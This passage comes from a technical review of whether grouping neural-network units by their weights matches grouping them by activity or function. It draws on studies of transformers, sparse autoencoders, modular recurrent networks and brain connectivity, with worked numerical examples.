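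An appendix to the study contains evidence that seems to support a match. Hod and colleagues trained networks on pairs of unrelated digits placed side by side, then looked at which pixels the units in each first-layer group followed. Almost all the groups, whether based on weights or activity, responded mainly to one side of the image, as had seemed plausible for such networks.

Even so, the groups could have mostly different members. Suppose a layer has 256 units, half for each side of the image, and each method divides each half into four groups of 32. If the two methods divide a half in unrelated ways, each weight-based group shares eight units with each activity-based group on its side. Every group then contains units for just one side, but the adjusted Rand index is only 0.12.

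Neither the paper nor its appendix reports an agreement score between the two partitions, but the appendix uses the comparison to argue that the groups aren't just sets of redundant units. Activity should be better than weights at finding near-copies, so if redundancy explained the results, activity-based groups should have done reliably better than weight-based ones, and they didn't. The appendix also argues from VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should have fewer redundant units. This argument is hard to check because the tables give exactly the same numbers for these networks in the lesion and visualisation tests, and at least one set is presumably a copying error.

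### Weights against activity in a language model

*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of grouping as ways to reduce the computation a transformer needs. A transformer's feed-forward layers (its blocks of ordinary neurons) contain most of its parameters, but only a few of their neurons are active on any one input. If neurons that are active together were in the same group, a program could run only the groups it needed.

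In the language model T5-Large, each of these layers has 4,096 neurons, which Zhang and colleagues divided into 128 groups of 32 in three ways. First, they grouped neurons with similar incoming weights, using a form of k-means that keeps the groups equal in size. Second, they built a graph in which each edge was weighted by how strongly two neurons were active together on training examples, then divided it so that heavily weighted edges fell within groups. Third, they used arbitrary groups as a control.

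They then ran the model with only 20% of the neurons in these layers, choosing the groups afresh for each input. The table gives its accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The full model scores 89.5%. The ideal choice is made after looking at which neurons are active. The trained router is a small network that predicts which neurons will be active, and the crude router compares the input with the weights of one randomly chosen neuron from each group.

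| Groups | Ideal choice | Trained router | Crude router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 87.3 | 84.1 | 36.3 |
| Similar incoming weights | 88.8 | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| Active together | 89.1 | 87.5 | 68.5 |

With the trained router, grouping by weights was as good as grouping by activity. On the other two tasks, classifying the sentiment of a sentence and reading comprehension, the two groupings were within half a point of each other. This is not a demanding test of a grouping, because even arbitrary groups came within about two points of the full model when the choice of which groups to use was ideal.

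The groupings differ much more in performance with the crude router. A single neuron should represent a group with similar incoming weights well, but on MNLI the weight-based groups did no better than arbitrary ones, and not much better than guessing. A likely reason is that the neurons in many of these groups were only somewhat alike. The 32-point gap also suggests that the two methods grouped the neurons differently, since identical groups would have performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many neurons the groups shared.

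Their method also differs from that of Filan and colleagues because it groups neurons with similar incoming weights, rather than neurons with strong connections to one another, and ignores outgoing weights. Even a perfect match with activity would therefore show only that similar incoming weights lead to similar activity. The match was close enough in practice for others to rely on it. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) groups neurons by incoming weights in the same way. For newer layers in which an extra matrix gates each neuron, it clusters the gating weights instead.

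### Activity against influence on the next layer

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked whether residual stream coordinates that are active together also have similar effects on the next layer. They studied three language models, treating each coordinate as a unit. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B have 4,096 coordinates each, and Gemma 4 E4B has 2,560.

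They ran each model on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and recorded the value of every coordinate at the last position. For each layer, they built a graph that linked each coordinate to the 20 others it correlated with most strongly, positively or negatively. They then divided each graph into communities, finding between 6 and 87 depending on the layer and model.

Fernando and Guitchounts measured influence using the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate leaving a layer changes when each coordinate entering it changes slightly. To see how well the communities fit this table, they in effect sorted its rows and columns by community and replaced each entry with the average of its block. They then measured the share of the table's sum of squares that remained. Averaging loses less when coordinates in the same community have similar effects and respond similarly to changes.

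The communities did better than random groups of the same sizes, but this did not require training. OLMo's developers published checkpoints from different stages of its training, including one from before it began. In that untrained network, the communities did significantly better than random groups in all 32 layers. The median z-score, the number of standard deviations above the random average, was 19.2, the largest for any model or checkpoint. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that a large part of the match comes from the architecture, and recommend that anyone who studies communities in activity also test an untrained network.

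Part of the effect could come from the residual stream, whose coordinates mostly pass through an untrained layer unchanged, so the layer's Jacobian is close to the identity matrix. If the same 50 communities are used before and after the layer, replacing each entry of a 4,096-coordinate identity matrix with its block's average keeps 50/4,096 of the matrix's sum of squares, compared with only about 1/4,096 if the groups before and after are unrelated. If the random comparisons used different groups on the two sides, real communities could easily score higher just because they persist from one layer to the next.

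What did emerge with training was a link between a coordinate's place in the communities and the size of its effect. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how evenly a coordinate's correlations were spread over communities, using the participation coefficient

$$P_i=1-\sum_c\left(\frac{k_{ic}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $k_{ic}$ is the total weight of its lines to community $c$ and $k_i$ the total weight of all its lines. A coordinate with all its lines in one community scores 0, and one with its lines split equally between two scores 0.5. The researchers compared the top and bottom tenths of this ranking by how much the layer amplified a small change in each coordinate.

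| Model | Layers where boundary coordinates were amplified more | Median difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0 of 32 | 0.01 |
| OLMo, step 471,000 | 14 of 32 | 0.12 |
| OLMo, end of pretraining | 24 of 32 | 0.25 |
| Llama | 16 of 32 | 0.13 |

In Gemma, by contrast, boundary coordinates were amplified more in only four of the 42 layers, and less in 13. Fernando and Guitchounts found that boundary coordinates tend to have larger effects in layers that mostly stretch or shrink the stream along fixed directions, and smaller effects in layers that mostly rotate it.

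The layer counts depend heavily on the algorithm used to find communities. With three alternative algorithms, the count for fully trained OLMo was 4, 8 or 12 instead of 24, and the count for Llama ranged from 1 to 15 instead of 16. All of them gave zero for the untrained network, so the conclusion that training creates the link is much better supported than any particular count. The differences are also small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

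This study compares one partition with a table of effects but doesn't cluster the effects. A coordinate's amplification also measures only the size of its influence on the next layer. Two coordinates that a layer amplifies equally could make different output words more likely, and the Jacobian of a single layer can't show what either does to the final output.

### Features that agree

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) report the clearest case of agreement between two partitions, but they grouped features from a sparse autoencoder instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature and often corresponds to a recognisable topic or type of word.

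The study used about 16,000 features from the residual stream in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. To group the features by activity, the researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of features was active within the same block of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). They tried five ways of turning these counts into similarities. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables, matched the geometry best. To group the features by geometry, they measured the angles between the features' directions. They then ran spectral clustering on both sets of similarities and compared the results using adjusted mutual information.

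The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that of shuffled labels. In a separate test, a simple classifier predicted a feature's activity cluster from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. The clusters also matched recognizable kinds of text. When there were two clusters, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three clusters, the prose cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and one mainly for long scientific papers.

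A result 954 standard deviations above chance can still reflect a weak match between the clusterings, because chance agreement hardly varies when there are 16,000 features. For two clusters of equal size, it would correspond to an adjusted mutual information of roughly 0.06, and for ten to about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical. The result rules out coincidence, but the clusterings could still disagree about many individual features. Li and colleagues claim the match only for coarse groups.

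The result also provides little information about the language model's weights. The directions are weights of the autoencoder, which learned them from the model's activations, so their geometry depends on the model's activity. The researchers did not test how removing a cluster affects the output. They showed that two descriptions of the model's activity agree at a coarse scale, but not that the model's weights and function match.

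### Structure–function coupling as a tool

Neuroscientists use the term structure–function coupling for the relationship between the brain's wiring and its activity, and some machine-learning researchers have borrowed the idea. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which units to prune.

The researchers begin with the similarities between the activity of the output units, which they call artificial functional connectivity. They use these similarities to extract the main pattern of shared activity for each class, once for images the network classified correctly and once for images it misclassified. The difference between the two patterns indicates which activity accompanies correct answers. They score each unit in the earlier layers by how well its weights align with these differences, and remove the units with the lowest scores. They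 then freeze the pruned layers and retrain only the output layer.

A small digit classifier and a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when 70% of their parameters were removed. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a VGG-16 network lost 20 percentage points, compared with 47 to 51 under three competing methods. One competing method did better on a two-layer convolutional network. In the language model BERT, the method did only about as well as ranking neurons by the size of their weights.

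Illeperuma and colleagues combine weights and activity into one score, so despite its name, their method doesn't measure how closely structure and function are coupled. Their results can show that the score picks out useful units, but not whether weights and activity would group those units in the same way. *Beyond topography* (2025) measures this coupling more directly, in a network trained so that neighbouring units on an 11-by-11 grid become similar. For each of the 121 units, it calculates the average correlation between the unit's incoming weights and those of its neighbours, and does the same for activity. The two measures are on the same scale and cover the same units, but they compare neighbours on a grid rather than clusters.

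### Which pairs have been compared

| What was grouped or measured | Study | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Activity or input sensitivity, and effect on the output or loss | Lange and colleagues | Membership |
| Direction of features, and how often they are active together | Li and colleagues | Membership |
| Strength of connections, and correlated activity | Hod and colleagues | Importance and coherence of the groups |
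| Similar incoming weights, and joint activity | Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy with a fifth of the neurons |
| Correlated activity, and effect on the next layer | Fernando and Guitchounts | One partition with a table of effects |

Neither of the two studies that directly compare cluster membership uses the wiring of the network under study, and the only two that group units by wiring don't compare membership. None of the five compares a partition of the weight graph with one based on ablation profiles, although that comparison matters most to anyone hoping to find a network's working parts without running it. Comparing weight-based and activity-based partitions would be easy to start, because Hod and colleagues have published code that produces both for the same networks. The main thing missing is a score for how well the two partitions agree, with random groups drawn from within each layer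 as a baseline.

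## When separate wiring produces separate function

A researcher can also fix the wiring in advance, train the network, and test what each part does. If separate wiring were enough to produce separate functions, a network built from two nearly independent halves would learn a different function in each half.

### Two modules and one shared bit

Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each. Each module is fully connected internally, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exist. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

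The modularity score Q is easy to calculate for this design. A module of $n$ neurons has $n^2$ internal connections, and $pn^2$ connections run in each direction between the modules, so $1/(1+p)$ of all connections are internal. Chance would make half of them internal, which gives

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac12=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

For two modules of 25 neurons, the score works out as follows:

| Connections in each direction | $p$ | Q |
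|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 125 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

Two equal modules with a score of 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5, still have 69 connections in each direction to carry one bit.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. For probing, they froze the trained network and trained a new network to recognise a digit from one module's activity. For ablation, they trained a new readout to recognise the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module and recorded the loss for each digit. For correlation, they compared a module's activity on pairs of inputs that share one digit, to see which digit its activity depends on.

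Each method gives a number $M(m,k)$ for how closely module $m$ is linked to digit $k$. If $b$ is the value when there is no link, such as 10% accuracy from guessing among ten digits, the specialisation score is

$$\bar M(m,k)=\frac{M(m,k)-b}{1-b},\qquad F=\frac12\Big|\big[\bar M(0,0)-\bar M(0,1)\big]-\big[\bar M(1,0)-\bar M(1,1)\big]\Big|$$

Suppose a probe can recognise a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time, which gives normalised values of 0.94 and 0.50. If the other module has the same accuracies for its own digit and the other digit, $F$ is 0.44. If both digits are equally easy to recognise from both modules, $F$ is 0, however well the network performs its task.

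All three measures showed only weak specialisation even in networks with Q above 0.4, then rose sharply as Q approached its maximum. In an earlier version of the experiment, from 2021, Béna and Goodman used modules of 100 neurons and partly different measures. Two of these measures began to rise only above a Q of 0.49. The third was based on how many of the 5% of weights best at recognising one digit lay in each module. It rose from the start, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4.

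The agreement between these different measures is reassuring, but probing can detect information that the network never uses. In the 2021 experiment, a retrained readout could recognise digits very well even from a module whose recurrent weights were random, because the module's activity still contained much of the image. Béna and Goodman dealt with this by passing each module's output through just five neurons before the readout. The 2025 ablation measure also relies on a new readout, so it doesn't directly show how much performance on the original task drops when a module is missing.

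### Inputs, spare capacity and timing

Whether the modules specialised depended on their inputs as well as the connections between them. Specialisation disappeared when Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be the same, because recognising one digit then revealed much about the other. Specialisation was stronger when the inputs were letters, with a different set for each module.

Specialisation also depended on the inputs, and was substantially lower when both modules received both images. Small modules still specialised to some extent, apparently because neither had enough neurons to recognise both digits. Larger modules could each recognise both. This limits what can be inferred from Q, which counts only the recurrent connections. Two modules with no connections between them could both recognise both digits if they received the same images.

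When each module had its own image, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules, whereas Q depends only on the fraction. A Q of 0.49 allows 6 connections in each direction between modules of 25 neurons but 100 between modules of 100 neurons, which can carry far more information. Networks with the same Q can therefore differ in how specialised their modules are.

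Specialisation also depended on the readout. In some networks each module had its own readout, and the more confident one determined the answer. These networks specialised less than those with a shared readout, often because one module came to make all the decisions and so had to represent both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying context are arguably specialised roles too, but their measures detect only a preference for one digit.

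Specialisation also changed while a network was running. With a steady image and many connections between the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images, which provide new information at every step, it kept falling. In another test, each digit appeared at a random time. If only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialise in it, even the one that normally handled the other. The wiring stayed the same throughout, but researchers who measured a module's function a few steps apart could assign it different roles.

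### One network, several patterns of function

Echo state networks are useful for separating wiring from function because training leaves their internal connections unchanged. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag (2022), in *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks*, compared two such networks with the same pattern of connections. How strongly units influenced one another was largely independent of the wiring in the network with well-chosen parameters, but was determined by the wiring in the network with poor parameters.

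The difference comes from indirect influence, which travels through other units. The talk *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, listed by World Wide, describes a sparse echo state network in which every unit could influence the others, often through intermediate units. The researchers measured these influences with Shapley values, as in the later work on activity and contribution.

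A simple calculation shows how parameters could matter this much. If we ignore the activation function and every connection multiplies a signal by 0.9, a path of two connections passes on 0.81 of the signal, nearly as much as a direct connection. If every connection multiplies the signal by 0.1, a path of two passes on only 0.01, a tenth as much as a direct connection, so the direct wiring dominates. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes neither the n-cut nor Q, so clustering by weights would give the same groups in both networks, although influence spreads through them very differently.

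A single network can have more than one functional grouping. Lu and Bassett (2018), in *Invertible generalized synchronization*, trained networks of 2,000 neurons with sparse, random and fixed internal connections to imitate two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Rössler, using one set of output weights for both. After training, the output fed back into the network, which could then produce either pattern on its own. A brief external signal could switch it from one pattern to the other without changing any weights.

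Lu and Bassett grouped the neurons by correlated activity, once for each task. In their example network, the Lorenz task gave three communities and the Rössler task gave two. Across 100 networks, correlations during the Lorenz task were significantly stronger within the Lorenz communities than between them, but not significantly stronger within the Rössler communities. The reverse was true during the Rössler task. No single partition based on the weights could match both sets of communities.

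The communities were still related to the wiring. On average, connections were significantly stronger within communities than between them for both tasks, and stronger within the Rössler communities than within the Lorenz ones. Random networks have denser and sparser regions by chance, and activity may follow some of them in one task and others in the next. However, Lu and Bassett examined only the fixed connections, not the trained loop from the output back to the input, which also links neurons. Their result may therefore understate how much the complete wiring explains. But including the loop would not remove the need for two partitions, because it is also the same in both tasks.

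### Training the weights to form clusters

Ordinary training produces only weak clusters in the weights, so some researchers have added a reward for stronger ones. In the experiments of Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, the reward is the share of a layer's squared weights that connect units in the same module:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same module}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

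With $k$ equal modules, random weights score about $1/k$, and a layer with no connections between modules scores 1. Golechha and colleagues usually used four modules and chose their members arbitrarily, which is reasonable because the units of a layer are interchangeable before training. A small transformer trained to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) reached a score of 1 in every component and still solved its task completely.

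The researchers switched off one module at a time to test whether it was necessary for a task, then switched off all modules except one to test whether the remaining module was sufficient. In a network trained on small colour photographs, one module was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. However, arbitrary groups of units in a network trained without the reward also specialised in particular classes, so the module's specialisation may not have come from the wiring.

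Results in language models were no better. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions in several categories. Its modules hardly specialised in any category, whether or not training rewarded clusters, and the clustered version performed worse. In GPT-2, clustering did reduce overlap between modules. Of the examples that a single module could answer correctly, most could be answered by only one or two modules, whereas in the ordinary version three or four could often answer the same example. But less overlap does not mean that each module has a recognisable function, and for about 80% of examples, no module of the clustered GPT-2 could give the right answer alone.

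Clustering did reduce the number of parameters needed to recognise each class of photograph. Golechha and colleagues removed connections from each network until only those needed for a given class were left. The remaining circuits had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The clustering reward acted on connections that make up less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so deleting those connections can't explain the difference. A researcher would have less to examine in the clustered network, even though its modules had no clearer roles.

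These experiments cluster individual weight matrices. Separating the weights in one layer may not be enough to separate function, because information can still reach the modules by many other routes. Earlier layers can send the same information to every module, much as Béna and Goodman did when they gave both modules both images. In GPT-2, the reward applied only to the feed-forward layers, so the attention heads and the residual stream could still mix the modules' outputs.

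### Making modules compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, controlled how the network used its modules and left the weights free to form any pattern. They divided a layer of an image classifier into four modules and, for each image, kept only the most active one. Training rewarded a clear choice of module for each image and roughly equal use of the modules overall. The modules also competed for a limited number of neurons. The usual classification training used the class labels, but the reward for choosing modules did not.

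The researchers then measured the mutual information between an image's class and which module was most active. With four modules, this can be at most $\log 4$, or 1.39.

| Training on 100 classes of photograph | Accuracy (%) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8 | 0.036 |
| Reward for clustered weights | 57.7 | 0.049 |
| Competition for inputs | 57.8 | 0.649 |

Competition raised mutual information far more than clustering the weights, which had almost no effect. The modules also made sense, since similar classes, such as different kinds of dog, tended to use the same one. The training partly explains the gap because it directly rewards clear and balanced choices of module, which high mutual information requires.

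The ablation results were less clear. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that responded to it most often, removed one module at a time, and compared the accuracy lost on that module's classes with the accuracy lost on the rest. The table shows the results for two layers, in percentage points, from one training run of each kind. The last column is 4 if the modules divide the classes equally and 1 if one module has all of them.

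| Training | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap | Effective number of modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 3.39 |
| Clustered weights | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 2.48 |
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 3.99 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 3.32 |
| Clustered weights | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 1.71 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 3.99 |

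In the second layer, competition produced hardly any more class-specific damage than ordinary training, while clustered weights produced twice as much. So clustering the weights may have affected function in a way that did not show up in the mutual information. But clustering divided the classes very unevenly, and in the third layer one module had 86 of the 100. Competition divided them much more evenly, which is its clearest advantage in this test.

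In a further control, Rossigneux and Haroun rewarded the same choices but kept all the modules active during training. They could still tell a lot about an input's class from which module was most active, but accuracy fell when they then used only that module, because the modules had learned to rely on one another. A module can therefore respond to a class without being able to handle it alone. The researchers didn't measure whether competition also clustered the weights, so their work shows that rewarding separate use can produce separate roles, but not what wiring those roles require.

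### Separating activity and then checking the weights

In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) examined the weights of a recurrent network. They divided its neurons into two equal groups and trained it to perform a task while keeping the mutual information between the groups' activity low. A second network estimated the mutual information throughout training. They used two tasks: remembering two independent bits, and separating a Lorenz signal and a Rössler signal from their sum.

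On the memory task, Q for the two groups averaged 0.30 when calculated from correlated activity and 0.11 from the recurrent weights. Without the pressure to reduce mutual information, activity-based Q was about −0.02. Ten of the 20 networks had a weight-based Q below 0.1, which Tomoda and colleagues describe as functional specialisation without clear structure. But in the one such network they show in detail, one group performed nearly all of the memory task while the other produced mostly noise. The groups shared little information because one was nearly useless, so these networks are poor evidence that two working functions can develop without separate wiring.

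The signal task provides better evidence. Here the researchers trained networks with and without an L2 penalty:

| Training on the signal task | Q from activity | Q from weights |
|---|---|---|
| With L2 penalty | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Without L2 penalty | 0.380 | 0.013 |

Removing the penalty left the separation in activity unchanged but almost eliminated the separation in the weights. At least in these networks, activity can therefore be separate without clearly separated recurrent weights. Values can be compared within each column but not between the two, because correlations and weights have different baselines.

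In both tasks, the activity score rose early in training and the weight score rose more slowly. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that functional specialisation comes first and probably drives the change in structure. A simpler possibility, which would also explain the effect of the penalty, is that small but important changes in the weights also came early but were hard to detect among the random initial values. Suppose the average weight is 1.1 within groups and 0.9 between them. Q is then 1.1/(1.1 + 0.9) − 0.5, or 0.05. If a penalty later reduces both averages by 0.8, to 0.3 and 0.1, Q rises to 0.25, although the difference between them is still 0.2.

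### Do these results apply to large networks?

Most of these networks are tiny, and many of the experiments use two modules and two convenient sub-tasks. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that such a simple setting might itself prevent specialisation, and that by measuring only the two modules they built, they could miss functions spread across both. It isn't clear whether specialisation is more likely in a large language model. Their results suggest that it emerges when capacity is scarce, and a large model has more units but also many more tasks that must share them.

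Experiments on larger networks provide only limited evidence. Competition worked in two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, where mutual information exceeded 1, but those tests did not separate the wiring. Golechha and colleagues separated the wiring in language models, but only by fine-tuning models whose units already had roles. Arbitrary modules may have cut across those roles, and the short fine-tuning may not have been enough to reorganise them. Training a language model from scratch with separate modules could give a different result. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that their modules may have been the wrong size for the tasks they tested.

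Separate wiring does not always produce separate functions. In small networks with two digits to recognise and a module for each, the modules did not develop separate functions even when nearly 90% of the possible connections between them were missing. A counterexample in a small network is enough to disprove a general rule, but these experiments can't show how often wiring and function diverge in large networks.

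In Béna and Goodman's networks, specialisation increased as the connections between modules became fewer, and it was strongest when the modules also had separate inputs, unrelated digits and little spare capacity. Finding two well-separated groups in a weight graph is therefore a reason to test them for separate functions, but researchers should also check what information reaches each group and whether either could do the other's job. Béna and Goodman give the same warning about wiring diagrams of brains.

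## Wiring and activity in brains

Neuroscientists have grouped the same neurons or brain regions in two ways, by wiring and by activity or influence, and scored how well the groupings agree. This comparison is missing for trained networks.

### Three kinds of connectivity

Structural connectivity is the brain's physical wiring. In living people, researchers estimate it with diffusion MRI, a scan that detects the directions in which water molecules move. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can trace the large bundles of fibres between regions (tractography). Researchers often use the number of traced lines between two regions as the strength of their connection, as Betzel (2020) explains in *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution*. The method is coarse, since the smallest volume in a scan contains about a million neurons. Tractography also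 has known biases that hide or distort some bundles.

Much finer maps are possible in small animals. Researchers cut the nervous system into thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and follow each neuron from slice to slice to find its synapses, the contacts through which it signals to other neurons. This produces a wiring diagram called a connectome. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its first connectome appeared in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a large gap in that map among the neurons of the ventral cord.

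Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of two neurons or regions, and is nearly always computed as a correlation. In people, researchers usually measure it while the person rests in the scanner without a task, using functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity.

A correlation between the activity of two brain regions has no direction and doesn't show that one region affects the other. To measure causal influence, researchers can stimulate one neuron and record how others respond. Each response reflects every route from the stimulated neuron to the recorded one, including routes through other neurons.

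| Connectivity | Typical measurement | Closest match in an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Diffusion MRI or electron microscopy | The weight graph |
| Functional | Correlated activity | Correlated activations |
| Causal | Stimulating one neuron and recording the rest | Nudging one unit and measuring the change in the others |

Stimulating a neuron is more like slightly changing a unit's activation than removing the unit. It also shows how other neurons respond, not how well the animal performs a task, so it can't replace an ablation profile.

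### Predicting correlations from human wiring

In 2009, Honey and colleagues measured structural and functional connectivity in the same people. Direct connections accounted for about half the variance in functional connectivity, according to Neudorf, Kress and Borowsky (2021), in *Structure can predict function in the human brain*. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The review *Beyond tractography in brain connectivity mapping with dMRI morphometry and functional networks* gives a lower typical range of 0.3 to 0.6, which would be 9% to 36% of the variance if these are ordinary correlations.

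Much of the mismatch comes from pairs of regions that have no direct connection. Honey and colleagues found that such regions can still have strongly correlated activity, which *Comparison of Local Information Indices Applied in Resting State Functional Brain Network Connectivity Prediction* takes as a sign that direct connections don't fully explain the correlations. Signals can travel through intermediate regions, and a third region that drives two others can make their activity rise and fall together. Indirect connections explained some of the variance that direct ones did not. But researchers can't infer the wiring from the correlations alone.

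The distance between regions makes even the successful predictions hard to interpret. Betzel points out that nearby regions are more likely to be connected and to have correlated activity. The two measures could therefore agree quite well because both depend on distance.

*Distinct structure-function relationships across cortical regions and connectivity scales in the rat brain* compared functional connectivity with two maps of the wiring. One map came from diffusion MRI and the other from tracers, which are substances that neurons carry along their fibres. Functional connectivity correlated with the diffusion map but not significantly with the tracer map. If errors in diffusion MRI only weakened the correlation, the tracer map should have matched better, because tracers give more direct evidence of wiring. Diffusion and functional MRI may share a bias, though the difference could also arise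 because the two maps describe the wiring at different scales.

### Brains without the main bridge

Cutting a connection is a better test of whether wiring causes correlations. The corpus callosum, with more than 190 million fibres, is the main bridge between the two halves of the brain. Betzel describes an experiment in which surgeons cut it in macaque monkeys. Correlations between the halves fell soon afterwards, presumably because the regions could no longer exchange signals directly.

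In 2011, Tyszka and colleagues scanned eight adults born without a corpus callosum and found nearly normal networks of correlated activity spanning both halves of the brain. *Increased cognitive complexity reveals abnormal brain network activity in individuals with corpus callosum dysgenesis* also cites reports of intact resting networks in people with this condition, and adds that they generally have milder problems passing information between the two halves than people whose corpus callosum was surgically cut.

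Deleting a connection from an artificial network before training is likewise very different from deleting it afterwards, because a network that never had the connection can learn to manage without it, while a trained network may depend on it. The brains of people born without the bridge may also be wired differently in other ways. Szczupak, Ferraz and colleagues (2021) report that its abnormal development causes new patterns of both structural and functional connectivity. So the intact networks in these people show that correlated activity doesn't require this bridge, but they don't show that it can arise without suitable wiring.

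The networks may also be less normal than functional MRI suggests. *The Role of Corpus Callosum Development in Functional Connectivity and Cognitive Processing* looked at faster activity, at 8 to 12 cycles per second, and found weaker connectivity between and within the two halves of the brain. The people with the weakest connectivity in certain regions also did worse on tests of verbal speed and executive function.

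Cutting the corpus callosum doesn't abolish every resting network either. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* analysed seven patients who had had at least part of it cut. Only one, whose cut was at the back, showed all ten standard networks, but most of the others still had several. A missing network in a single patient is hard to interpret, because a scan of one healthy person may not show all ten clearly.

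### Structural and functional communities

Two sets of connections can correlate well and still form different clusters. Seguin, Mansour L and colleagues (2022), in *Network communication models narrow the gap*, compared the clusters directly. They combined scans of 1,000 adults into one structural and one functional network of 200 regions, and analysed each half of the brain separately.

The reference was a well-known division of the brain into seven functional systems. One of these is the default mode network, a set of regions that are far apart but have correlated activity. Earlier studies had found this network by clustering functional connectivity but not by clustering structural connectivity, and white-matter connections between some of its parts are weak or absent.

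The number of clusters could have distorted the comparison, so Seguin and colleagues varied it. They ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times at each of 1,000 settings, which produced between two and 50 clusters. They then scored every partition against the seven systems using adjusted mutual information.

Brain systems form patches on the cortex, so almost any patchy partition would match them better than randomly scattered labels would. Seguin and colleagues therefore rotated the reference partition across the cortex 50,000 times, which moves the patches but keeps them intact. This control has much the same purpose as shuffling labels within the layers of an artificial network. Both structural and functional clusters matched the real systems better than chance in this stricter test, except at the coarsest settings.

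The structural clusters matched less well, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. The published percentages imply that the structural network's best score was about 72% of the functional network's best score. Even the functional network scored below 0.5, so a structural partition that scores 0.3 is much better relative to the functional network's score than relative to a perfect score of 1.

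This comparison probably understates the mismatch between structural and functional clusters across the whole brain. Structural clusters usually stay within one hemisphere, while functional clusters often include matching regions in both. Seguin and colleagues left out connections between the hemispheres because tractography maps them poorly, so their scores don't reflect this difference.

They next asked whether indirect routes could explain part of the gap. Before clustering, they replaced the direct connections with estimates of how easily signals could pass between every pair of regions. The most successful estimate was communicability, which in its basic form is

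$$C=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{W^k}{k!}$$

where $W$ is the table of connection strengths. The table $W^k$ adds up all routes of $k$ steps between each pair of regions, including routes that double back, and dividing by $k!$ makes long routes count much less than short ones.

Suppose region A connects to B and B connects to C, both with strength 1, and A has no direct connection to C. The communicability between A and B is 1.37. Between A and C it is 0.59, which is 43% of the value for a directly connected pair. Clustering based on communicability can therefore group A and C together because of the route through B.

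Communicability raised the best agreement score by 7.9% and closed 20.5% of the gap between the structural and functional networks. It closed about 27% on average across all numbers of clusters. On a second score, based on matching each system to one cluster, the gap narrowed by between 25% and 48%. Most of the gap usually remained. Estimates that assume signals travel along a single efficient path helped less, and one of them slightly lowered the average agreement.

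Simulations also suggest that brain regions communicate over many parallel routes. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* switched off about seven billion combinations of regions in a model of the human connectome to calculate each region's influence on every other. Regions strongly influenced others they were not directly connected to. Communicability described the pattern of influence well but underestimated influence over long routes.

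Several different models of how each region behaves gave effectively the same pattern of influence. This seems to conflict with results from the echo state networks of Fakhar and colleagues, where the same wiring could produce quite different patterns. But the researchers had adjusted the main brain model to match recorded human activity, whereas one of the echo state networks had deliberately poor settings. Wiring may largely determine influence within a brain's normal operating range, but not for every possible setting.

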